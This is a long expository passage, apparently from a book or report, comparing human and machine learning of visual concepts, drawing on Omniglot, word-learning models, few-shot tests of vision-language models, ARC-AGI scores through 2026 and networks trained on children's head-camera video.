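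None of these results covers the strongest systems of autumn 2026 at full effort. The closest evidence comes from Rasheed and colleagues, who let each system use its strongest suitable reasoning setting. On counting, GPT-6 Astra scored 82.7%, the five other systems between 69.6% and 80.3%, and people 94.0%. The researchers don't specify which tests make up this score, but they list Vo's test alongside two ordinary counting tests. If the score is a plain average of these three, Astra must have scored at least 48% on Vo's test, because perfect scores on the other two would contribute only 66.7 points. The best of the five leading models in the original study scored 20% on that test, and models trained specifically to count averaged 36%. So the newest systems have probably improved a great deal on pictures that contradict expectations, but how close they are to people on such pictures is unknown.

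### A face on the side of a bus

In the Chinese city of Ningbo, cameras at a road crossing photographed pedestrians who crossed on a red light, and a facial recognition system identified them and displayed their faces on a public screen. In November 2018 the screen showed Dong Mingzhu, who chaired the appliance maker Gree Electric, with a message that she had broken the law, though she had not been there. Shen reported in *Facial recognition camera catches top businesswoman "jaywalking"* that the cameras had captured her face in an advertisement on the side of a bus driving through the crossing.

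The system identified the right person, but it failed because nothing in it established that the face belonged to someone crossing the road. A picture of a person, like the plush tiger, is both a rendition and a look-alike. "Dong Mingzhu" is the right answer if the task is to name the person in the advertisement, but the wrong one if the task is to record who crossed the road. More training on faces would have made the system better at the first task without preventing the error in the second.

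The traffic police admitted the mistake on the social network Weibo and deleted the record. They also announced that they had upgraded the system to avoid such errors, according to the Chinese news outlet Caixin (Tang, 2018). Engadget (2018) noted that it was unclear what the police could have changed. Plausible remedies include checking that a face has a walking body below it or that it is not moving as fast as a bus, but the announcement is weak evidence that the police found one that works.

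Which kind of error matters more depends on what a system is for. In Ningbo the harm came from treating a picture as a person. A driving system that made the same mistake might brake unnecessarily, but one that failed to recognise a child in a tiger costume could kill the child. Making such a system more likely to recognise people in unusual clothes may also make it more likely to react to pictures of people, so engineers need to measure both kinds of error.

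The Ningbo case shows that a system in use could mistake an advertisement for a pedestrian, but not how often this happened. To estimate that, we would need to know how many advertisements with faces passed the cameras and how many the system recorded as people. The reported cases are also not a random sample. Dong was famous enough for the public to notice the mistake. An unknown model on a poster might not have matched anyone in the database, and few people would have noticed if she had.

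The absence of further reports is similarly weak evidence that the upgrade worked. If the system still misread a share p of such advertisements, the probability that n of them would pass without an error is

(1 − p)^n

With an error rate of p = 1%, the chance of finding no errors in n checks falls below 5% only when n reaches 299. The police would therefore have needed to check about 300 advertisements with recognisable faces, and find no errors, to be reasonably confident that the error rate was below 1%.

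## Learning a new visual concept from a few examples

A vision-language model may recognise a cartoon tiger because its training data contain thousands of them. To test how well a system learns something new, researchers use things that are very unlikely to be in its training data, such as letters from unfamiliar alphabets, invented animals and rules made up for a puzzle.

Training on related things still helps both people and machines. Someone who sees an Armenian letter for the first time already knows a lot about how people write letters.

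### One look at an unfamiliar letter

The best-known test of this kind uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems, with 20 handwritten copies of each. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) compared people and machines on it. The learner sees one drawing of a new character and must find the same character among 20 from its alphabet, all in another person's handwriting. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. Forty people who took the test online were wrong 4.5% of the time, and might have done better if they had been given a reason to take their time.

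The researchers' own model, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), treats a character as a small program for drawing it. To make up a character, BPL chooses a number of strokes and assembles each one from a library of simple pen movements. It then decides where each stroke begins, which can be in a free spot or at the start, at the end or partway along an earlier stroke. To produce one particular drawing, it runs this program with small random changes to the movements, size and slant, and turns the pen's path into pixels. The probability of the whole process is a product of three parts:

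P(character, drawing, image) = P(character) × P(drawing given character) × P(image given drawing)

BPL learned these probabilities from images of 964 characters in 30 other alphabets and recordings of the pen movements that drew them.

To recognise a character, BPL searches for programs that could have drawn the example, keeps the five best, and adjusts them to fit each candidate. It then chooses the candidate that they fit best. BPL was wrong in 3.3% of trials, or about 13 out of 400, so the result does not show that it is better than people. The error rate was 13.5% for a convolutional network that had learned to label the 964 background characters, and 8.0% for a network designed to compare pairs of images.

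BPL's accuracy depended heavily on its use of strokes. Its error rate rose to 14.0% when it could use only one continuous stroke per character. Strokes also let BPL draw new examples of a character, which a classifier cannot do. In one test, judges saw nine drawings of a new character by people and nine by BPL, and had to say which set came from the machine. They were right 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. When they could watch the drawings appear stroke by stroke, they were right 59% of the time.

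### What happened when networks caught up

By 2019 researchers had reported error rates close to the human one for several neural networks, but often on an easier version of the task. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) points out that many researchers had drawn the 20 candidates from different alphabets, which makes them easier to tell apart. Many had also enlarged the training set with copies of characters rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, counting each copy as a new character. A popular method called a prototypical network had an error rate of 4.0% under these conditions, and 13.7% when Lake and his colleagues retrained it for the original task.

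Two years later, a network passed the human score on the original task. Polis and Ilin (2021), in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, built a network that takes two images at once and uses attention to match their parts. It was right 97.5% of the time without any added rotations. It reached 100% when it also used the fact that each of the 20 test images showed a different character, but this makes the task easier because each confident match narrows the options for the remaining images.

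The 30 background alphabets are far more than most people can read, so Lake and colleagues had also released versions of the task with only five. The table shows percentage errors on the original task. The last column averages the errors from two different sets of five alphabets.

| Learner | 30 background alphabets | 5 background alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5 | – |
| BPL (2015) | 3.3 | 4.2 |
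| Simple convolutional network (2015) | 13.5 | 23.2 |
| Prototypical network (2019) | 13.7 | 30.1 |
| Polis and Ilin's network (2021) | 2.5 | 21.0 |

The learners all get one example of each new character, and only their earlier training differs between the columns. When trained on five alphabets, the network that had beaten people made about eight times as many errors as before, while BPL's error rate hardly changed. Adding rotated characters to the training data brought the network's error rate back down to 4.9%. That is a good result, but the engineers had to know that rotating a character produces a plausible new one.

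BPL's advantage also comes partly from its engineers, who built in the knowledge that characters consist of strokes and that strokes join at certain points. Because it relies on this knowledge, BPL would be useless for recognising a tiger. Lake and colleagues call such built-in assumptions controversial but so far necessary for learning from so little background. A later model, described in *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (2020), needed less manual design. It combined neural networks with drawing programs, had an error rate of 5.7%, and could also draw new examples and invent new characters.

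Letters suit this approach well because the process that produces them is short and well understood. Polis and Ilin's network matched corresponding strokes when it compared two letters. But when they trained it on photographs, it attended more to similar textures than to corresponding parts.

### Why three examples can say more than one

In the Omniglot task, only one of the 20 candidates is right. Learning a new word is harder, because a single example fits many possible meanings. A child who hears "fep" while looking at a toy Dalmatian could take it to mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals. In a 2007 study, Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people one or more examples of a new word and asked which other objects it applied to. They explained the answers with a rule from probability theory.

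Let h be a possible meaning, |h| the number of things it covers, and X a set of n examples. The prior P(h) is how plausible the meaning was before the learner saw any examples. If h covers all the examples, then

P(h given X) is proportional to P(h) / |h|^n

and if h fails to cover one of them, its probability is zero. The rule assumes that someone picked the examples at random from the things the word covers. If "fep" meant "animal", it would be a strange coincidence for three random feps all to be Dalmatians. Dividing by |h| once for each example measures how strange.

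Suppose there are 10 Dalmatians, 100 dogs and 1,000 animals in the child's world, and every animal the child has seen called a fep was a Dalmatian. The table gives the probability of each possible meaning of "fep", first with equal priors and then with a made-up prior under which "dogs" starts out 20 times as plausible as "Dalmatians" or "animals".

| | Dalmatians | Dogs | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
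| Equal priors, one example | 90.1% | 9.0% | 0.9% |
| Equal priors, three examples | 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| "Dogs" favoured, one example | 33.2% | 66.4% | 0.3% |
| "Dogs" favoured, three examples | 98.0% | 2.0% | under 0.1% |

The lower half of the table is closer to how people behave. They tend to assume that a new word names a middle-sized category such as dogs, and they narrow it when every example is a Dalmatian. They don't need to be told that a poodle is not a fep. But the narrowing depends on how the examples came about. If the only dogs in the street happen to be Dalmatians, a third Dalmatian gives no further reason to narrow the meaning.

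The formula is easy to apply once the learner has a list of possible meanings and a prior for each, but it supplies neither. In *Visual Concept Learning*, Jia, Abbott and colleagues took the possible meanings from ImageNet's tree of categories, where Dalmatians fall under dogs and dogs under animals. They measured a meaning's size by counting the lowest-level categories under it, and took the prior from earlier work that had adjusted it to fit human judgements. To place each photograph in the tree, they trained a classifier on 1.2 million labelled images. The classifier was right only 41% of the time, and the system allowed for its errors.

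The finished system could learn a concept from five photographs, and came closer to people's judgements than standard methods did. But people had already built the tree and labelled the 1.2 million images. The system could not have learned "striped things" from any number of examples, because no branch of the tree groups them together. BPL has the same limitation, since it can only learn concepts that can be drawn with a few pen strokes.

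### A rule about polygons

Some concepts depend on how things are related, not on what they look like. The group that tested networks on glass figurines and outline drawings studied three such relations in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*. In the hardest task, each picture showed two polygons, one with a red dot in the middle. The picture belonged to one category if the polygon with the dot had more sides than the other, and to a second if it had fewer.

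The researchers took AlexNet and ResNet-50, both already trained on ImageNet, and trained them further on 16,000 pictures of polygons with three to five sides. On new pictures of the same kind, AlexNet was right 99.7% of the time and ResNet-50 100%. The researchers then doubled the number of sides, turning triangles into hexagons, squares into octagons and pentagons into decagons. Both networks' accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing.

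AlexNet had answered "more" to every new picture. The researchers suggest that the networks had learned to use the angles at the corners, though they did not test this. In the training pictures, a dot in a pentagon, which has 108-degree corners, always meant "more", and a dot in a triangle, which has 60-degree corners, always meant "fewer". Hexagons, octagons and decagons all have wider corners than a pentagon, which would explain why AlexNet always answered "more".

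Twelve people learned the task from 150 pictures, with feedback after each answer but no explanation of the categories. As a group, they did as well on the new polygons as they had at the end of training. But one person did well in training without finding the rule, then failed on the new polygons, much as the networks did. That person may have memorised a separate answer for each pair of shapes.

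The other two tasks gave similar results. AlexNet learned to classify two irregular shapes as the same or different with 82.2% accuracy, but was near chance on shapes it had not trained on. ResNet-50 was 99.8% accurate at detecting whether a dot lay inside a closed curve, but its accuracy fell to about 60% when the curves were larger or were replaced by rectangles.

These are old networks, and the people had the unfair advantage of already knowing the concepts "more", "same" and "inside". They only had to work out which one the researchers had in mind, while the networks had to learn the relation from pictures alone. Later research cited by other psychologists found that networks with broader earlier training generalise "same" and "different" better than networks trained from scratch. The failure is therefore good evidence about what these networks learned from these pictures, but much weaker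 evidence about neural networks in general.

### Children and a network with the same six lessons

In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) tried to compare children and a network under more similar conditions. They taught 24 children aged five to seven six new categories with names such as "modi" and "zorg". Membership in a category depended on an object's shape, size or surface pattern. For each category, the children saw six pairs of objects for six seconds per pair. The experimenter named the objects in one, three or all six pairs and otherwise just said "Look at these!" The children then picked out the members of the category from 12 new objects.

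The network was an 18-layer ResNet that learned from the same pairs. The table shows the average proportion correct for pairs that were easy to compare because the two objects differed in as few ways as possible.

| What defines the category | Children, 1 label | Network, 1 label | Children, 6 labels | Network, 6 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Pattern | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
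| Size | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

With one label, the children had no trouble with shape and the most trouble with size, while the network showed the reverse. The contrast was sharper when the pairs also differed in other ways. On size, the children scored between 0.48 and 0.62 and the network scored 1.00. On shape, the children scored between 0.79 and 0.94 and the network scored at most 0.60.

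A learner therefore needs fewer examples when the category fits what it already expects. The children expected a name to go with a shape, as toddlers do with "dax", which helped them with shape and may have misled them about size. Extra labels made no reliable difference to the children overall, but helped the network wherever it had not already reached its best score.

The network and the children were not compared on equal terms. The network went through the pairs 200 times, and for the pairs without names it still received a signal indicating whether the two objects belonged together. The children saw each pair once, without that signal. The researchers also scored the children only on how many of the six modis they found, so a child who picked all 12 objects would have had a perfect score, whereas they marked the network on every picture. With 24 children spread over 18 conditions, each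 figure for the children is based on about eight of them. The opposite patterns for shape and size are too large for this to explain easily, but small differences between cells mean little.

### New names in the prompt

A vision-language model can learn a category without further training. The user puts some labelled pictures into the prompt and asks about another picture. The model's weights do not change, so what it learns lasts only while the examples remain in its input.

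In *Learning a Doubly-Exponential Number of Concepts From Few Examples*, Sucholutsky, Zhao and colleagues tested how much a learner can get from four pictures. Each picture showed an alien, and eight made-up words each named one feature, such as a round body or a dashed antenna. For each word, the learner saw which of the four aliens it applied to. Four pictures allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 patterns of yes and no. But a word that applies only to aliens 1 and 2 divides the pictures the same way as a word that applies only to aliens 3 and 4, so the opposite pattern would teach nothing different. That leaves eight usable patterns, one for each word.

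People who studied the words one at a time gave the right meaning 65% of the time. They later labelled new aliens with all eight words correct 40% of the time, compared with 20% for people who had skipped that stage. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 76% after the same preparation and 50% without it. These scores seem to count single words, where guessing gives 50%, so they can't be compared with the 40% for people. Two vision-only networks performed at chance on six of the eight words. The researchers think knowledge of language helped both people and o1, which is plausible, but o1 also differs from those networks in nearly every other respect.

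A learner also has to know where a new category ends. *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) used 90 images of familiar objects, hybrids such as a boar crossed with a toaster, and entirely invented objects. The researchers gave each object a made-up name, then altered it step by step, for example by removing parts or bending its shape. Thirty adults and five vision-language models rated from 1 to 7 whether the original and altered objects could share the name.

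Largely the same changes had the most effect on people's and models' ratings. Missing parts and distorted shapes lowered both more than changes in colour or background did. But the models kept applying the names after much larger changes. After ten rounds of removing parts or distorting the shape, people's average rating was below 3, which means they rejected the name, while most models still gave ratings between 4 and 6.

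Some of this was a general tendency to agree. When the researchers showed one of the models, Qwen2-VL, two completely different objects, it gave a rating of 6 in 30% of cases. The models were also small or inexpensive and dated from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers found faults in 18% of a sample of the altered images. Still, the same mistake causes trouble with costumes and toys.

### One example and a few counterexamples

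Counterexamples can show a learner where a category ends. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, November 2026) reports the most recent test of this. The title comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who asked how a linguist could know what "gavagai" means from hearing a speaker say it as a rabbit runs past. In the test, a model sees one picture that belongs to a new category and a few that do not, then classifies others. The pictures show artificial animals that combine a shape, a texture and a pattern, and one of these three defines the category.

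The researchers scored the answers by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on members of the category and on non-members, so guessing gives 0.5. They ran the two commercial models with and without a hint that the category depended on exactly one feature, which was a shape, a texture or a pattern.

| Model | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.748 | 0.904 |
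| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.714 | 0.886 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.605 | 0.671 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.551 | 0.659 |

Comparing the pictures by CLIP's image vectors alone gave 0.608. So with the hint, the best commercial models are good at this kind of learning and do far better than a simple comparison of visual similarity. Shape was the easiest feature for them and pattern the hardest.

Ogata and colleagues attribute the drop without the hint to a weakness in working out which meanings to consider, which is only partly fair because the pictures may not determine the answer. Suppose the example is a cat-shaped, woolly animal with stars, and the counterexample is a dog-shaped, woolly animal with stars. Cat shape must be part of the definition, but the category could be "cat-shaped", "cat-shaped and woolly", "cat-shaped with stars" or all three together. A smooth cat without stars belongs only to the first.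 A model can exclude that cat without making a logical error if it starts from a different prior than the researchers, who had decided that one feature is enough. Their main results include no human scores, so it is unclear how often people would make the same assumption as the researchers without the hint.

To separate errors in seeing from errors in reasoning, the researchers also gave some of the open models a correct written list of each picture's features. InternVL3.5-38B scored 0.959 with this list and 0.681 with its own descriptions, so most of its errors came from misreading the pictures. Qwen3-VL-32B rose only from 0.714 to 0.777, so it often drew the wrong conclusion from correct information. Its score without the hint rose from 0.551 to 0.693 when the researchers asked it to list the possible meanings, eliminate those that the counterexamples ruled out, and then answer.

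A second set of pictures showed 297 species that biologists had described since 2025, which the models had probably seen little of in training. The models had to recognise each new species from one photograph, with three photographs of other species as counterexamples. GPT-6.1 Terra averaged 0.862 and Gemini 4 Argon 0.852. Both scored over 0.92 when the other species came from a different branch of the same phylum, a very broad grouping, but only about 0.76 when they came from the same genus. A new beetle looks much like thousands of known beetles, so distinguishing it from distant relatives requires little new learning. The same-genus scores are more informative, though some closely related species are hard for anyone to tell apart in a photograph.

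### Puzzles with a hidden rule

In the 1960s the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard devised puzzles in which the solver has to find the rule that separates two small groups of drawings. One group might contain large shapes and the other small ones, or the spirals in one group might turn clockwise and those in the other counterclockwise. Unlike the categories in the tests above, the rule can concern anything, and the solver has to state it.

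*Bongard in Wonderland*, a 2025 study by Antonia Wüst and colleagues, gave these problems to vision-language models including o1. The models solved some but frequently failed, even when the drawings showed something as simple as spirals. They also made mistakes when the researchers told them the concepts and asked only which drawings fit. So part of the difficulty was seeing the drawings, as it was for InternVL in the later test. These results are for models from 2024 and early 2025 and don't show what the systems of late 2026 can do.

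The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus uses coloured grids instead of drawings. François Chollet published it in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Every square of the answer must be right, so a guess is very unlikely to succeed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, now calls this version ARC-AGI-1.

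A solver can produce the correct grid without finding the intended rule. To study this, researchers use ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles in the same format that each illustrate one basic idea, such as "inside" or "above and below". In a 2025 study, Claas Beger and colleagues asked models and people to state the rule in words as well as complete the grid. When the models received the grids as text, the best of them matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on superficial regularities more often than people's did. In a puzzle about "inside", for example, a model might base its rule on the inner shape always having the colour with the lower code number, and get the right answer without applying the concept of containment.

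When the models received the grids as images, they got far fewer answers right, but many of the rules they stated were the intended ones, which they then failed to apply. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' ability with text and understated it with images. Stated rules are imperfect evidence, because models and people do not always report the rule they used, but such rules can show that a high score on ARC-AGI-1 does not settle whether a model understands.

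### Scores on ARC-AGI from 2024 to 2026

In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, or 87.5% with far more computing power. OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles, so it had seen puzzles of this type before, though not the test puzzles themselves. By early 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 98%, at 52 cents per puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 77% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version the Foundation made in 2025.

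ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player has to learn what each action does and what the goal is by trying things. People can solve all of the games. The score depends on both whether the player succeeds and how many actions it needs, so a system that finds the answer only after a long search gets little credit.

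| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3, early version | 75.7% (87.5% with more computing) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% (OpenAI's own figure) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 77% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
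| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The last two scores, which the ARC Prize Foundation published in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* in September 2026, are for the same model on the same day. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. It sends the model what happens on the screen, returns the model's moves to the game, and controls how much of the earlier play the model can consult. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use its developer's own tools, in this case OpenAI's features for managing long inputs.

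Memory probably explains the 37-point gap. A player learns these games by keeping track of what each action did, and a model that loses this record has to repeat its experiments, which uses up actions and lowers its score. We can't tell from the two totals which of OpenAI's features made the difference. The Foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The 99.9% fairly describes what Astra can do with software that suits it, but comparing it with Claude Opus 5's 30.16% would mix a difference between models with a difference between harnesses.

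Even the lower figure is far above the 0.5% of six months earlier. It is no longer reasonable to say that AI systems cannot work out an unfamiliar rule from a little evidence. The test games are not public, so ordinary memorisation probably does not explain the improvement. But developers can train their models on many similar games, and the scores do not show how much of the improvement came from that. The games also use simple coloured shapes, so success at them is little evidence that a system can recognise a new animal in a photograph or a drawing.

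### Few examples in the prompt, many in training

All of these scores for vision-language models and reasoning systems measure how much a finished model learns from a few new examples within a prompt or a game. They don't measure how efficiently the model learned over its whole training, and a model can score well because its developers trained it on enormous amounts of data. Training on millions of varied tasks may teach a model how to learn from examples, much as the background alphabets taught the Omniglot networks how letters vary.

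The five-alphabet version of Omniglot is useful because it accounts for both new examples and earlier training. It holds the number of new examples at one and cuts the background from 964 characters to about 146. Polis and Ilin's network would have looked more efficient than people if they had reported only the result with 30 alphabets. Outsiders cannot retrain GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon on less data to run such a test, just as they cannot retrain them without drawings. These models could therefore score highly with one example in the prompt even if their earlier training was very inefficient. Earlier learning should be counted for people too, since the five-year-olds who recognised a modi after one label already knew thousands of words.

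People and models also differ in what they retain. Many of the children who heard "chromium" once still knew something about the word a week later. A vision-language model that has learned a new species from a prompt retains none of it in the next conversation, unless its developers or users store the examples and supply them again. Ogata and colleagues list this among the limits of their test, which treats each category separately and does not measure whether learning one helps a model with the next.

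## Models that learn from a child's visual experience

A five-year-old who recognises a modi after seeing one labelled example already has five years of visual experience. If that experience supplies as much visual data as a large network's training set, the child's advantage may come from the data rather than from a better way of learning. Researchers have examined this by estimating how much children see and by training networks on video of what they see.

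### How many pictures a child has seen

People move their eyes roughly three times a second and take in most of what they see during the pauses, which are called fixations. By the age of three, a child who is awake for twelve hours a day has had about

3 × 3,600 × 12 × 365 × 3 = 142 million fixations

This is about 110 times the number of labelled images in ImageNet's competition set (1.3 million) and roughly a third of CLIP's 400 million pairs. But a child who looks at the same bowl for a minute doesn't get 180 different pictures in any useful sense. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, therefore made four estimates, which differ in how often they count a new image. Applied to the same three-year-old, their four rules give these totals:

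| What counts as a new image | Images by age three |
|---|---|
| Every fixation | 142 million |
| Every second | 47 million |
| Every eight seconds | 5.9 million |
| Every minute | 0.8 million |

By the last rule, the child has seen fewer images than ImageNet contains. The networks' totals are just as uncertain, because training usually repeats the same collection several times. The networks Huber's team compared were trained with up to 90 passes over ImageNet, or about 115 million pictures, which is close to the child's total number of fixations.

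A child sees far fewer different objects in each category than ImageNet contains. Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues analysed head-camera images from 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months at 87 mealtimes (*A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, 2025). For each infant, the most common object accounted on average for 48% of the appearances of a category such as cup or spoon, and the three most common for 78%. An ImageNet category has about a thousand photographs, most of them presumably of different objects.

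Children hear objects named far less often than they see them. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses home recordings of 48 children, which contain an average of 697 utterances an hour. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare each utterance with the video frame recorded at that moment. About 10% of the utterances referred to something visible. This includes the 7% that named it, and most of the remaining 3% were phrases like "look at that!" If a child is awake for 4,000 hours a year, as the researchers assume, they would hear about 590,000 named examples by the age of three, a little under half of ImageNet's total. This estimate is rough, because human checks suggested that nearer 16% of utterances referred to something visible, and many of the families had high incomes and may not talk to their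 children as other families do.

These counts differ because they measure different kinds of data, each useful for learning something different. Many views of one cup show how its appearance changes with angle and light, while a variety of cups shows how one cup can differ from another. Names show which things people group together. A three-year-old has seen many views of individual objects but few different examples of each kind of object, so whether a child needs less data than a network depends on which kind of data is counted.

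### Children and networks on distorted pictures

If people cope well with unfamiliar pictures because of a lifetime of visual experience, young children should do much worse than adults. Huber and colleagues tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Each picture appeared for 0.3 seconds, and the participant then pointed to one of 16 icons to identify it. Some groups saw photographs with salt-and-pepper noise, and others saw smeared photographs.

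The four- to six-year-olds made more mistakes than the adults even on undistorted photographs, but mainly in certain categories. They recognised 36% of the clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but did nearly as well as adults on cars and aeroplanes. Distortion reduced the children's and adults' accuracy by about the same proportion. On pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, 88% of the children's decisions followed the shape, so they seem to rely on the same cues as adults.

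Two networks trained on ImageNet did much worse on the distorted pictures than the youngest children, although they had processed about as many images by the higher estimates of the children's input. Networks trained on far larger collections did as well as people or better. One of them, SWAG, went through 3.6 billion images twice in training. It was right about 65% of the time on moderately and heavily distorted pictures, as were the 13- to 15-year-olds. By the highest estimate, those children had made about 779 million fixations, so SWAG had needed at least nine times as much input.

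How images are counted matters more for BiT-M, a network that was trained on 14 million images and was about as robust as a six- or seven-year-old. At one new image every eight seconds, a child of that age has seen about 13 million images, so the two look equally efficient. But when Huber's team counted the network's repeated passes over its images, BiT-M also needed substantially more images than the child.

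The experiment makes it unlikely that people become robust by slowly gaining experience of distorted pictures during their school years. Experience in the first four years could still explain it, since a child has had about 190 million fixations by the end of them. The researchers chose photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments, which probably favours people over networks. None of the pictures were drawings, so the result applies to noise and smearing and may not extend to cartoons.

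### Learning words from head-camera video

Training a network on a child's data is a more direct way to separate the learner from the data. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and three colleagues trained one on 60 hours of video from a camera worn by one child. The network learned in much the same way as CLIP, by matching video frames with the words spoken at the time. Afterwards it could choose the right picture for a word, both from frames of the child's recordings and from photographs of objects the child had never seen. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) repeated the work with recordings of three children aged 6 to 32 months. They transcribed the speech automatically, which gave them seven times as much data. The network again learned to connect words with objects, though its accuracy varied from child to child.

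Frank and colleagues extended the method to 2,441 hours of video and separated learning to process images from learning which words go with which things. They left already trained image networks unchanged and trained only the connection to words. In the test, the model received the name of a common object, such as "ball", and had to choose the matching picture from four stock photographs. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

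The model was right 81.6% of the time with an image network trained on about 1.7 billion internet pictures. With image networks trained only on the children's video, it was better than guessing but far less accurate. The internet-trained networks also did better on frames from other children's recordings, so the resemblance between stock photographs and internet pictures does not fully explain the gap. Both kinds of image network could sort the stock photographs into categories almost perfectly, so the difference seems to arise when a model has to learn from the clutter of a real home.

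So the speech children hear is good enough to teach a model the names of common objects, but only if the model can already see well. The 81.6% doesn't show what a model can learn from a child's amount of data, because the image network trained on about twelve times as many pictures as a three-year-old has had fixations. Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake argued in 2024 that a network can learn high-level visual representations from a child's recordings without strong built-in assumptions. That may be true, but networks trained on such video have generally performed much worse than similar ones trained on ImageNet.

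Most of what the model learned about words came from a small part of the speech. When Frank's team trained it only on the 10% of utterances that referred to something visible, its accuracy rose to 88.8%. Removing those utterances lowered its accuracy sharply. Video from one child or a few was about as useful as the same amount of video from many.

The models also learned at a different pace from children. They began to connect words with objects after a small amount of data and then improved gradually. Children recognise few of the tested words at their first birthday, although by then they have been awake for more hours than the whole collection contains. In their second year they learn very quickly. The researchers suggest that memory, attention and the ability to infer what other people mean all mature during that time. A single figure for a child's sample efficiency would hide this change.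 The models appear to learn faster than children do in the first year, but the models' vision was already trained when they began learning words, and the children's scores come from their parents' reports of which words they knew.

### Predicting what moves

In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) looked for a better way to learn from the same kind of video. They used 868 hours recorded by 34 children, about three months of waking life. In each training step, their network receives one complete frame and 10% of the patches of a frame from less than half a second later, then predicts the remaining patches. The complete frame already shows what the objects look like, so the few patches from the later frame mainly show how the objects and the camera have moved.

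Once the network is trained, the researchers get answers from it without labelled examples by slightly altering its input and comparing its predictions. To find the outline of a toy, for example, they move one small patch of it and check which other pixels the network predicts will move too. Those pixels probably belong to the same object. To judge distance, they use two views of a scene, as from a left and a right eye, and measure how far each point shifts between them.

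The network was over 90% accurate at judging which of two points was farther away, better than several large vision-language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o. It tracked points in real videos about as well as specialised systems trained on labelled data, but slightly less well in simulated videos. It matched one well-known system trained on labelled data at outlining objects, and was slightly worse than another, SAM2. It scored close to 100% on most tests of simple physics, such as predicting what happens to an object when a hand moves the one supporting it. The physics tests were lenient, because a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting picture was.

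A version trained on 132 hours of video from one child did about as well on most of the tests, even when it saw the clips only once and in roughly the order they were recorded. Training on about 7,000 hours of more varied video improved performance only modestly. But performance dropped substantially when Aw and colleagues used the same children's video and hid equal shares of both frames during training. This is good evidence that the learning method limited earlier networks as much as the recordings did.

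The method includes a good deal of human design. The researchers wrote a procedure for extracting each kind of answer, which they compare to circuits that evolution might have built into the brain. They had no scores from children on the same tests, so the comparison with specialised systems is only indirect evidence that the network learns as well as a child. They say their work does not address how children learn named categories. The network might outline a plush tiger perfectly, but nothing in its training would connect the toy with a photograph of a tiger or the word "tiger".

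### A few objects seen many times

In the 1980s the psychologist Carolyn Mervis kept a diary of the things her one-year-old son saw and the names he heard for them. Most of his experience of ducks came from three objects: a lifelike toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. Mervis worried that he could not learn the general idea of a duck from so few examples. All three were renditions of ducks, one of them a cartoon character, so he had seen renditions from the start.

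Infants do generalise from such experience. Between 6 and 12 months, they tend to look at the correct one of two pictures when they hear a common name, even if the object shown is new to them. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that seeing the same few objects over and over may help. In their mealtime recordings, images of an infant's favourite cup were often nearly identical but sometimes very different, for instance when the cup was upside down or half hidden. When the researchers linked the most similar images of each category, they found dense clusters with sparser connections between them, a structure they call "lumpy".

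To test whether this structure helps, the researchers built two pairs of small training sets, each pair with a uniform set and a lumpy set drawn from the same sources. The first pair used computer-generated views of aeroplanes, beds, bottles, cameras, cars and chairs, with six objects per category. In the uniform set, each object supplied about 17% of its category's images. In the lumpy set, one object supplied 35%, the share they had measured in the infant who contributed the most data. The second pair used photographs of the faces of six kinds of animal. The uniform set had one picture each of 250 animals per kind. The lumpy set repeated one animal many times, partly in mirrored copies, and averaged about 190 different animals per kind.

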